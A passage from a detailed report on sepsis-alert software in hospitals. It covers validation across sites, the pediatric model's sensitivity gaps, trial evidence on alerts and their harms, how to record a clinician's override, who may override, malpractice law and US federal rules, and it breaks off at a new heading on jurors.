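Lyons and colleagues warned of such differences in a 2023 study of version 1 of the Epic model at nine hospitals. They later supplied separate results for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The review's pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a margin of error of 0.61 to 0.70 for the average. Real differences between results accounted for 99.7% of the variation, so an individual hospital's AUROC can fall well outside that range.

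*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites published AUROCs for version 1 that range even more widely, from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences between hospitals probably do not explain all of that range, because the lowest value matches Kamran and colleagues' result for scores from before clinicians had acted, and the highest matches an evaluation that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis.

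The four health systems that tested version 2 in 2023–25 were quite different from one another. Michigan and OHSU each contributed a large specialist center, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed a single hospital that serves many patients with few other options for care. Black patients made up 66% of encounters at Emory and 5% at OHSU.

An alert threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer cases, perhaps far fewer, if it had used Emory's threshold. Physicians who move between hospitals therefore can't assume that the absence of an alert means the same thing in both.

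The researchers also compared the model's AUROC across subgroups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it closely followed each group's rate of sepsis. Two groups can have equal AUROCs even if the model misses a larger share of sepsis cases in one of them at the hospital's chosen threshold, so a hospital should also compare sensitivity at that threshold.

All of these tests took place in the United States, as did the two studies that press reports in other countries have drawn on, the 2021 Michigan study and the 2022 study of TREWS at five hospitals. A limited search found no validation of the Epic, TREWS or ImmunoScore systems in another country, so a physician in Beirut or Zurich who receives one of these sepsis alerts appears to have no published local figure to start from. The Epic review does include a Swiss test of a different Epic tool, which predicts readmission, and notes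 that the Swiss hospitals had different patients and disease rates.

### A model for children

Epic offers a separate sepsis model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of it in 166,943 emergency visits at eight sites in New York. Sepsis was present in 189 of the children, and the model identified 36% of them. Of the children with an alert, 3% had sepsis (the positive predictive value), and 99% of those without an alert did not have it (the negative predictive value).

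The 99% gives almost no information, because 99.9% of the children did not have sepsis. A rule that never alerted would have achieved the same figure.

The children's alert is much stronger evidence of sepsis than its 3% predictive value suggests. Sepsis occurred in about 1 visit in 880, or 0.11%, so an alert multiplied the odds by roughly 27. Version 1 of the adult model had a predictive value of 12% at Michigan but multiplied the odds by only 1.9. A clinician who ignores the children's alert because 97% of alerts are false is overlooking how rare sepsis was in these visits. The alert's main weakness is that it missed 64% of cases.

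Sensitivity was lower in children under five, in smaller community hospitals and in Black children. The model identified only 22% of Black children with sepsis. The absence of an alert is therefore even less reassuring for a Black child, but the low sensitivity does not show that an alert deserves less attention. If the false-alarm rate is the same as for other children, an alert for a Black child still multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 17.

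Epic objected that the researchers had used the Phoenix criteria, which define sepsis in children by organ dysfunction, while the model's developers had used different criteria. This is a fair point about the definition, and the difference may explain some of the missed cases. It does not obviously explain why the model missed more of them in Black children, since the researchers applied the same definition to everyone.

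Epic also pointed to a 2025 study in which children with sepsis received fluids faster after Children's Healthcare of Atlanta introduced the model. This is probably *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which covered two emergency departments where an alert interrupted the nurse and led clinicians to call a team discussion. Children whom staff recognized as septic could have received fluids faster even if many other cases were missed.

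Even software built for children may not have been tested on all groups of children. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* used records from five US health systems, but it included only children aged two months or older and excluded those with a trauma diagnosis. A physician examining a six-week-old with a fever therefore could not rely on its accuracy figures.

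### Why "unvalidated" does not mean "ignore"

If nobody has tested an alert in maternity patients, its likelihood ratio for them is unknown, so a physician cannot use it to calculate a patient's chance of sepsis. A physician who ignores the alert for that reason is assuming that the ratio is exactly 1, meaning that the alert provides no information about sepsis, and that is also a guess. The physician can still judge the readings that triggered the alert, which are in the chart.

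Suppose TREWS flags two women on the same maternity ward. Ms J, 29, has come in for a planned cesarean the next day. She has a pulse of 98, a white cell count of 13,200 and a blood pressure of 108/62. She is breathing 16 times a minute, has no fever and feels well, and her creatinine is 0.5, the same as a month ago.

Late pregnancy explains both Ms J's pulse and her white cell count. After examining her and finding no sign of infection, the physician can decline cultures and antibiotics and ask a midwife to repeat the vital signs in an hour. Her normal examination and the explanation for each abnormal value justify the override. The system's lack of validation in patients like her only means that the physician has no reliable accuracy figure to weigh against these findings.

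Ms K, 33, had an emergency cesarean two days ago. Her pulse is 124, her breathing rate 26, her temperature 38.6°C and her blood pressure 92/50, and her abdomen has become more painful since the morning. Labor and surgery may explain a high white cell count, but not these signs. She could have septic shock from an infected womb, and she needs antibiotics, cultures and a senior physician at the bedside immediately. The manufacturer had not validated TREWS on her ward, but that would not justify overriding its alert.

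An alert in an untested group can also be wrong about sepsis and still point to an emergency. Mr L, 40, arrives half an hour after a motorcycle crash with a blood pressure of 84/50, a pulse of 130 and a lactate of 4.5. He was well before the crash, and an infection from it would not have had time to cause these findings. His physician can decline to treat him for sepsis but must look for bleeding at once. Preventive antibiotics for an open wound would be a separate decision.

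If a ward's staff discount alerts because the software has not been validated there, they cannot be reassured when it gives no alert either. A physician who cites the missing validation only when an alert is inconvenient is overriding the alert for some other reason.

An obstetrician who has seen 50 of these alerts, none in a patient with sepsis, has some local evidence, but the true rate of sepsis among such alerts could plausibly be as high as about 6%. That is above the illustrative threshold for antibiotics and far above the 1% threshold for an examination. She would need about 300 alerts without a case to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. Over that many alerts, a few cases might also have gone unnoticed unless somebody had checked what happened to every patient.

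### One override or a change for the whole group

An obstetrician may take years to see 300 alerts, but her hospital may see that many in months. The hospital can also count missed cases, which she cannot. A clinician's override should therefore apply to one patient, while a decision about all maternity patients belongs to the hospital, whatever the law requires of it. The hospital has three main options.

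A hospital can test the software silently by calculating scores without showing them to clinicians, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. This can take longer than hospitals expect when sepsis is rare. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 60 patients with sepsis, which means about 2,000 admissions if 3% of patients have it. If 1 maternity patient in 500 has it, the hospital needs about 30,000 maternity patients. That would take seven to eight years at 4,000 births a year, so several hospitals would have to pool their results.

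*Re-tuning* can mean changing the alert threshold or adjusting the model itself to local patients. A higher threshold on the maternity ward would reduce false alerts, but it would not correct a model that scores a creatinine of 1.0 as low-risk in a pregnant woman. Correcting that would require training the model on data from pregnant patients. Hospitals can adjust the model in Epic's version 2, but Bhargava and colleagues note that the ImmunoScore's FDA authorization does not allow this. A hospital dissatisfied with the ImmunoScore for a group of patients can only stop using it for that group or ask the manufacturer to seek a change.

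Switching the software off for a group of patients stops true alerts as well as false ones, so the hospital needs another way to detect sepsis in those patients, such as an early-warning chart with limits adjusted for pregnancy. The researchers who tested Epic's model for children in New York advised hospitals that want or need a screening tool to consider published ones with higher sensitivity. They worried that a model that misses most cases would give staff a false sense of security.

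A hospital that knows an alert performs badly in some group should not rely on clinicians to correct the problem by overriding individual alerts. On the ward in the first example, where 2% of patients have sepsis, staff would have to judge about 174 alerts per 1,000 patients to find seven true ones. Each unnecessary alert takes time and makes it easier to dismiss the next one out of habit.

An obstetrician who keeps overriding alerts for the same reason should report the pattern to whoever runs the software, including how many alerts there were and what happened to the patients. Until the hospital changes the system, she still has to look at each woman it flags.

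## What happens to patients when alerts are acted on or dismissed

Some researchers have compared deaths among patients whose clinicians promptly confirmed the sepsis alert with deaths among other flagged patients. Others have compared wards or periods with and without an alert system. Neither comparison isolates overrides that followed a careful examination, so the results are only indirect evidence about such overrides.

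### Prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts

The best-known result comes from Adams and colleagues' study of TREWS, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics.

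Patients died less often when a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (margin of error 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. That works out to death rates of about 14% with confirmation in that window and 18% without it.

Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to confirm alerts or not, so patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may have done better partly for other reasons. A patient with a fever, a high lactate and an obvious pneumonia gets antibiotics quickly with or without an alert, and the physician confirms the alert while treating them. Nurses on a well-staffed ward answer alerts sooner, but they also give drugs sooner and notice deterioration earlier.

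*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a companion preprint on 469,419 encounters at the same hospitals, examined which alerts clinicians dismissed in patients who did have sepsis. A ratio above 1 in the table means clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert, after adjustment for the other factors. The last column is an inference about how each factor could distort a comparison of deaths.

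| Patient or alert | Ratio | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More severe acute illness | 1.46 | Makes confirmation look better |
| At most one of three key signs (raised lactate, abnormal white cell count, abnormal temperature) | 1.28 | Uncertain |
| Alert between 3 pm and 11 pm | 1.20 | Makes confirmation look better if evening care is worse |
| Alert between 11 pm and 7 am | 1.19 | Makes confirmation look better if night care is worse |
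| Age over 70 | 0.69 | Makes confirmation look worse |

Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were by comparing patients with similar recorded values. They also excluded patients already on antibiotics, whose teams had acted before the alert. These steps deal with much of the first problem, obvious cases, but adjustment cannot remove unrecorded differences, such as how ill a patient looked. Staffing is even harder to account for. The companion study adjusted for the shift, recent admissions and the number of recent alerts, but not for how many nurses and physicians were on duty.

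Faster treatment could plausibly explain a real benefit. Among patients with sepsis who received antibiotics within a day, Henry and colleagues found that the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The same differences between patients and wards could also explain part of this gap. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins University stood to earn revenue from Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

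### What became of the dismissed alerts

The comparison group for the 18.7% figure included every alert that nobody confirmed within three hours, so the figure does not measure the harm done by dismissing alerts. In the companion study, 3,722 alerts for patients with sepsis fell into that group. Clinicians had dismissed 1,632 of them (44%), and the other 2,090 had no evaluation yet. More than half of the group may therefore reflect slow or unrecorded responses.

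Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* repeats this figure. The counts below for dismissed and unanswered alerts come from subtraction. The researchers identified sepsis afterwards from the records.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 10,644 | 5,388 (51%) |
| Dismissed | 17,599 | 2,215 (13%) |
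| None entered | 3,348 | 430 (13%) |
| All alerts | 31,591 | 8,033 (25%) |

Clinicians' judgement helped distinguish patients with sepsis from the others who triggered an alert. Among the patients they evaluated, clinicians dismissed the alert for 29% of those with sepsis and 75% of those without it. A dismissal therefore had a likelihood ratio for sepsis of about 0.4, somewhat less reassuring than the illustrative 0.3 for a normal examination.

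Although 13% is above the illustrative 5% threshold for antibiotics, it doesn't necessarily mean the dismissals were unsafe. The on-screen question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, while the researchers also counted sepsis that developed later in the stay. Some of these patients were already on antibiotics, and a physician who dismissed the alert could still have ordered them. However, the true rate could be higher than 13%, because the researchers' definition of sepsis relied partly on clinicians' orders and could exclude patients whose sepsis nobody investigated after a dismissal.

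Henry and colleagues did not report how many patients died after a dismissal. They looked more closely at 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose clinicians answered it within three hours, and who received antibiotics within 24 hours. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). The analysis leaves out patients who waited longer than a day for antibiotics, for whom a wrong dismissal may have mattered most.

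### COMPOSER before and after its launch

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments before and after the COMPOSER model went live in December 2022. Of the 6,217 patients, 5,065 came before the launch and 1,152 in the five months after it. Nurses received the alerts and decided whether to call a physician.

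After the alert was launched, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without it. The difference is 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 lives.

More than half of that difference comes from a predicted rise in deaths that did not happen. Before the launch, 10.3% of patients had died, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The predicted rise accounts for the other 1.1. The prediction may be sound, since the model allowed for seasonal effects and the mix of patients. But its margin of error was 9.8 to 13.0%, and the actual figure was only just below that range.

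The changes in treatment also look small for such a large effect. Patients received antibiotics on time in 84.6% of cases, compared with a predicted 82.8%, a difference of about 21 patients. This change could explain 22 fewer deaths only if nearly all of those patients would otherwise have died. Faster treatment within the time limit may have helped others, and more patients in shock or with low blood pressure received the full fluid volume (59.3%, compared with a predicted 53.9%). Still, deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

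Boussina and colleagues knew of no other quality program running at the same time, but they accept that the launch may have drawn staff's attention to sepsis, in which case the benefit could fade. They had no comparison group from the same months. They also did not include patients without sepsis, so the study did not measure harm from false alerts.

The study gives a rough measure of what followed when nurses dismissed an alert. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a physician immediately. For an 80-year-old man with moderate illness, the researchers' model predicted antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage with that answer and 14.5 hours with "No Infection Suspected". All of the patients in this analysis had sepsis, so "No Infection Suspected" was always wrong or premature. The delay may reflect how puzzling these patients were, because a physician who never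 saw the alert might also have been slow to treat them. The margins of error for the two answers also overlapped widely, and the study did not report deaths by answer.

### Randomized trials

Randomization deals with the bias from obvious cases and well-staffed wards, but few randomized trials have tested machine-learning alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of these alerts. Only three measured results in practice: the TREWS and COMPOSER studies and one randomized trial from Thailand. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled a wider range of studies and linked alerts to lower mortality, though the link was less clear in intensive care than elsewhere.

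The table includes trials described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* and by Boussina and colleagues, along with the much larger Saudi trial.

| Trial | What triggered the alert | Patients | Result with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, Saudi Arabia | Fixed rule (qSOFA) | 60,055 on wards | Adjusted risk of death 15% lower, crude rate unchanged |
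| Thai hospital | Learned model | 574 with sepsis | Antibiotics within an hour in 68.4%, against 60.1% |
| Epic flag with a message to a pharmacist | Learned model | 598 with sepsis | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 |
| Early machine-learning alert | Learned model | 142 in hospital | Fewer deaths and shorter stays |

In the Thai trial, the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. There was little room for improvement, since 89% of the patients without the alert already received antibiotics within three hours.

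The Epic trial's result is surprising, given how poorly the older Epic model predicted sepsis at Michigan before clinicians had acted. But the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist's message together, at one hospital. A pharmacist who prepares a drug promptly can speed up treatment even if the software only flags patients the physician already suspects have sepsis.

SCREEN was far larger. According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), Yaseen Arabi of King Abdulaziz Medical City in Riyadh and colleagues randomly assigned 45 wards at five hospitals to nine groups. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert but chance decides when. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, describes how it worked:

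1. At first, the software ran silently on all the wards.
2. About every two months, the alerts became visible on five more wards.
3. A visible alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

SCREEN's alerts used qSOFA, a short bedside score that treatment guidelines now advise against using as a screen. Staff got an alert if a patient had two of its three signs (fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and altered mental state) within 12 hours. SCREEN therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of TREWS or COMPOSER, but it does test whether interrupting ward staff about possible sepsis can help.

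Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive-care trials, reports that 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on the other wards. But after adjustment for ward, period and patient differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (margin of error 7 to 23%), or about one fewer death per 206 patients screened.

A stepped-wedge trial needs this adjustment because wards switch to the alert as the trial goes on, so anything that changes over time affects the two groups unequally. This trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts and 5.2% of the others, and more of the patients with visible alerts had weakened immunity. The alert group was plainly sicker, but the whole benefit depends on how well a statistical model allowed for the pandemic,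 so the narrow margin of error understates the uncertainty.

On wards with visible alerts, only 14.2% of flagged patients had a lactate measurement within 12 hours and 14.4% received intravenous fluids, compared with 10.3% and 6.8% when the alert was silent. If the alert saved lives, it did so even though clinicians left out each of these steps for about six in seven flagged patients. Some of those patients may have already had a recent lactate result or not needed fluids, and the trial does not show whether treating more of them would have prevented more deaths.

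In a 2026 trial, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero used language models not to issue alerts but to give physicians near real-time feedback on how well they were meeting Medicare's quality measure for sepsis care. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths. The result is still a reason not to treat higher compliance with a sepsis protocol as proof that patients did better.

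### The harms of acting on false alerts

SCREEN is also the best source on harm because it counted outcomes in everyone admitted to the wards, with or without sepsis. The figures in the last column below are approximate because they come from applying the adjusted ratios to the rates on wards without visible alerts.

| Outcome | Rate without visible alerts | Adjusted ratio | Change per 10,000 patients |
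|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 0.85 | About 50 fewer |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 3.6% | 1.20 | About 70 more |
| Emergency call for a collapsed patient ("code blue") | 0.6% | 1.24 | About 15 more |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.5% | 1.30 | About 15 more |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 2.0% | 0.88 | About 25 fewer |

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, so the increase fits with overtreatment. During their ward stay, 80.8% of patients with visible alerts started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2% of those with silent alerts. That difference amounts to only about 370 extra patients on antibiotics, against roughly 40 extra bowel infections. Antibiotics usually cause far fewer than one infection for every nine courses, so more testing, chance or the changing mix of patients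 probably contributed. Resistant bacteria became less common, although overuse should make them more common, and after adjustment patients spent slightly more days free of antibiotics.

The rise in kidney treatment is larger and harder to explain. Some antibiotics damage the kidneys, and patients who survive longer have more time in which they may need dialysis. *electronic sepsis screening and mortality* cites changes in antibiotic treatment as a possible cause, and adds that the extra code blue calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests.

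None of these studies measured fluid overload directly. In SCREEN, a flagged patient was about twice as likely to receive intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert. Use of mechanical ventilators did not rise significantly after adjustment, which is mildly reassuring because excess fluid in the lungs can make a ventilator necessary. But this average does not rule out harm to the few patients with heart or kidney failure.

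No one counted missed alternative diagnoses either. A physician who confirms sepsis too readily may stop looking for another serious illness. In the TREWS data, about half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not meet the researchers' definition of sepsis. It is unknown how many of these patients received needless antibiotics or a late diagnosis, and Henry and colleagues say they had no way to measure overprescribing.

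How much attention alerts take up depends on how many there are. COMPOSER sent each nurse fewer than two a month. In SCREEN, a patient who triggered one visible alert typically triggered three. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were about 6% less likely to evaluate an alert for a patient with sepsis within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. A more extreme case is the health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts, which *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model.

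False alerts also take clinicians' time away from other patients. The TREWS and COMPOSER studies could not detect any resulting harm, because they counted deaths only among patients with sepsis. SCREEN's death rate also includes patients without sepsis. If its adjusted result is right, the alerts improved survival across the whole ward on balance, at least at that hospital group's workload.

### From an average benefit to a single override

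An alert system can help patients on average even if acting on every alert would be a mistake. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert and 12 of them have untreated sepsis. Assume also, as in the earlier illustration, that treating a patient without sepsis causes harm *H* and treating a patient with sepsis brings a benefit of 20*H*. The table compares three invented wards.

| Ward | Treated with sepsis | Treated without sepsis | Net benefit |
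|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 6 | 10 | 110 *H* |
| Alert, staff treat everyone | 12 | 88 | 152 *H* |
| Alert, staff examine everyone and treat 30 | 11 | 19 | 201 *H* |

A trial that compared either of the last two wards with the first would show that the alert helped. Yet the ward that withheld treatment from 70 patients did best, even though it missed one case of sepsis. If its staff had examined patients carelessly and missed six cases, its net benefit would have fallen to 96 *H*, worse than having no alert. The value of overriding an alert therefore depends on how well staff examine patients, which none of the trials above measured.

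The TREWS study is also limited as evidence about overrides because it compared deaths only among patients with sepsis. Every dismissal it included was therefore either wrong or too early. In the companion data, 15,384 of the 17,599 dismissals (87%) were for patients who did not meet the definition of sepsis. The comparison left out any harm those patients avoided, such as a drug reaction or an unnecessary liter of fluid.

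If each of the 2,215 dismissals in patients with sepsis had raised the risk of death by the full 3.3 points, a deliberately pessimistic assumption, about 73 patients would have died as a result, or one for every 240 dismissals overall. Treating everyone instead would have meant treating about 210 patients without sepsis for each death prevented. The actual increase in risk could be much lower if sicker patients and busier wards explain part of the 3.3 points, or higher for patients who waited more than a day for antibiotics. The average also combines dismissals by physicians who had examined the patient with dismissals by those who had only cleared the screen, because TREWS does not record which happened.

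Deaths alone would be a poor test of reasoned overrides. If 1,000 carefully overridden patients each had a 3% chance of sepsis, about 30 would have it, and raising their risk of death by 3.3 percentage points would add about one death. No hospital could distinguish that from chance. Researchers would do better to count patients whose sepsis went untreated for too long. When a physician examines a patient and decides to withhold treatment, researchers could also randomize whether a second clinician assesses the patient within the hour. Such a trial would show how often a second assessment changes the decision, and whether patients benefit when it does.

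## Recording an override and answering for it

TREWS recorded that a clinician had dismissed an alert, but not whether that clinician had examined the patient first. Such a record is of little use to the next nurse, a hospital reviewer or a court. All three need to know why the clinician thought sepsis unlikely enough to withhold treatment, and when someone planned to reassess the patient.

### What to write

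A defensible record covers six points, the second and third of which come from the bedside test described earlier:

1. what the clinician checked, and at what time
2. the finding or data fault that contradicts the alert
3. the diagnosis or event that explains the alert
4. which of the alert's requests the clinician still carried out, and which they declined
5. when the next check is due, and who will do it
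6. which results would reverse the decision

Mr H, whose alert fired as he walked to the door after two weeks in bed, might have this note in his chart:

> 10:55. Sepsis alert 10:40: pulse 120, breathing 24, while walking with physical therapy. Examined 10:50: pulse 88, breathing 16, BP 126/74, temp 36.8°C. Warm hands, clear-headed, feels as usual. Chest, abdomen, skin and IV sites clear. No worrying trend in overnight bloods. Exertion after long bed rest explains the alert; sepsis unlikely. No cultures, antibiotics or fluid bolus. Nurse Byrne to repeat vital signs at 11:50. Call me if resting pulse over 100, breathing over 20, temp 38°C or more, or any confusion: would then look for infection and lung clot. Dr. Lund

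The one-click alternative, "not sepsis", doesn't record why someone overrode the alert. It could mean that the physician examined Mr H, that he was already on antibiotics, that a reading was wrong, or that someone wanted to close the pop-up. If his pulse is 118 at 11:50, a nurse can find out from the note, but not from the click, whom to call and why.

William McDonnell, a pediatric emergency physician and lawyer, makes the legal case for the longer note in *Here Are Common Allegations in Missed Sepsis ED Claims* (2016). He says physicians can defend themselves far more easily if the chart contains their reasoning. According to the article, check boxes alone do not explain a decision well enough to protect the physician. This is based on a lawyer's experience rather than a measured effect, but it is consistent with the clinical argument.

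The Chicago clinicians Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed found the Epic alert's list of responses too short. A more useful list would offer separate options for "examined, sepsis unlikely", "already treated", "reading wrong" and "will assess by" (with a space for the time), plus one line for free text. Clinicians should write the note when they make the decision. If they have to write it later, the note should give both the time of the decision and the time of writing.

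### Who may override

A physician can decide that a patient probably does not have sepsis and withhold antibiotics. A nurse usually has a protocol to follow after an alert and generally cannot cancel the medical response alone. But nurses often see the patient first and sometimes find a reason the protocol would be dangerous.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes such a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse there for 14 years, to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear a routine volume of fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him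 to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart had a good reason to stop and demand a physician's decision, but it is less clear that withholding fluid altogether was right. The article doesn't report a final diagnosis or the patient's outcome, and the retrospective analysis mentioned earlier linked smaller fluid volumes to more deaths even in patients with end-stage kidney disease. The patient's low blood pressure also made septic shock possible, so she might have needed antibiotics immediately, whatever the physician decided about fluids.

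The physician heard the dispute by chance, and a hospital should not depend on that. A nurse who thinks one step is unsafe can hold that step, continue with the others and call a physician at once. The hospital should specify in its protocol whom to call and what happens if the nurse and the charge nurse disagree.

*EHR Sepsis Alert and Sepsis Huddle*, a protocol from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, gives nurses a defined part in the decision. After a first alert, the nurse records the child's mental state and how quickly color returns to the skin after pressure. The software uses these findings to determine whether the team should meet. If so, the nurse calls the charge nurse and the clinician who writes the orders to the bedside, so the nurse does not have to decide alone.

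Some hospitals require bedside staff to evaluate every alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that hers did, although about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. On accuracy alone, that policy is reasonable, since two assessments for each true alert would be far better than most sepsis software achieves. Mitchell's stronger complaint is that the alerts pull nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. A nurse in that position needs a colleague to take one of the patients, and permission to skip the alert would not solve the problem.

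Refusing a protocol carries a different risk from silently failing to follow it. NSO's *Nurse case study*, from a firm that insures nurses, describes a patient who lost parts of both arms and both legs after organ failure. The family sued, accusing the nurse of not following the hospital's sepsis protocol, and the defense's own nursing expert could not support her care. Nurses who object should record whom they called, when, and what the person answered. According to *Ignored Red Flags in ED Missed Sepsis Claims*, charts often lack these details, which lets the patient's lawyer argue that the nurse did nothing.

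### Reasonable care

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, that the clinician breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. An override matters to the question of breach. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that courts once relied mainly on what physicians customarily did, but now tend to ask what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

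An alert is part of that available knowledge. The physician does not have to follow it, but must be able to explain why a careful colleague could have made the same decision. Published guidelines can matter more in court than the alert, and *Ignored Red Flags* reports that guidelines are often central to lawsuits over missed sepsis. A physician who withheld antibiotics because infection was unlikely can cite the guideline in defense, provided the patient was not in shock and was still being monitored.

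In the United States, each side in a malpractice suit hires its own medical experts, and a jury of laypeople usually decides between them. German judges routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive. A physician's note therefore needs to be plain enough for an American jury to understand, whereas a German expert can judge the medicine directly.

Reported sepsis cases show how important the initial assessment is. Capozzola and Terrence describe the case of a man with pneumonia and a severe soft-tissue infection. The court found that the nurses had failed to screen him properly, pass on information and recheck his abnormal vital signs. It also faulted the physician for taking an incomplete history, examining him incompletely, not reading the nurses' notes and not ordering appropriate tests. A confident entry of "not sepsis" in the record would not have made up for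 these failures in his assessment.

In a Texas lawsuit, by contrast, the patient's widow lost at trial and on appeal, according to Legal Newsline's *Widow loses bid to revive lawsuit over husband's sepsis death*. Daniel Arredondo came to an emergency room with severe shoulder pain in 2016. A nurse screened him for sepsis and found stable vital signs, but he later died of a resistant staphylococcal infection. The appeal concerned the judge's instructions to the jury, so it does not establish that a normal screen is always enough.

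Hospitals can also face claims over how they set up an alert. *Same Issues Arise Repeatedly in ED Missed Sepsis Claims* lists problems with SIRS alert protocols among the recurring issues and notes that some hospitals exempt patients in the waiting room. A brief search found no ruling on a dismissed AI sepsis alert, though one may exist.

### What federal rules add

According to the FDA's clearance document for TREWS, the flag "should not be used as the sole basis" for determining sepsis or its risk. Clinicians are to use it with their own assessment and other laboratory data. This wording helps a physician who examined the patient and disagreed with the software, but not one who dismissed the flag unread and so made no assessment to set against it. A physician who gave needless antibiotics to every flagged patient also could not defend that decision by citing the flag alone. The wording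 is a condition on the product and does not settle whether a clinician was negligent.

In January 2026, the FDA also revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency issued the revision on January 6 and replaced it on January 29 with a version with a minor correction, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

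Software falls outside the device definition only if it meets four criteria. Two matter most for sepsis alerts. The software must support a professional's judgement without directing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendation. The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example of software that remains a device, because it provides a specific diagnostic output and supports urgent decisions. The FDA's commissioner presented the revised guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but in *5 Key Takeaways From FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington finds no fundamental shift.

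The guidance is non-binding and addresses software makers, so it gives clinicians neither a right nor a duty to override. It does explain that the FDA worries about urgent alerts because of automation bias. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to weigh other information. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no advice appeared. A recorded independent examination is some evidence that the clinician avoided both errors.

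A separate federal rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers health programs that receive federal money. The regulation reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits these programs from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the definition covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. Both a sepsis alert and a paper SIRS checklist therefore qualify.

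According to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected traits such as race or age as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Many sepsis models use age. A model that doesn't use race can still miss more cases in Black patients, as Epic's model for children did in New York. The general ban on discrimination also applies to the use of such a model.

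In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The list of those parts in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the section on decision support tools, which remains in force.

### How jurors judge a physician who rejects AI advice

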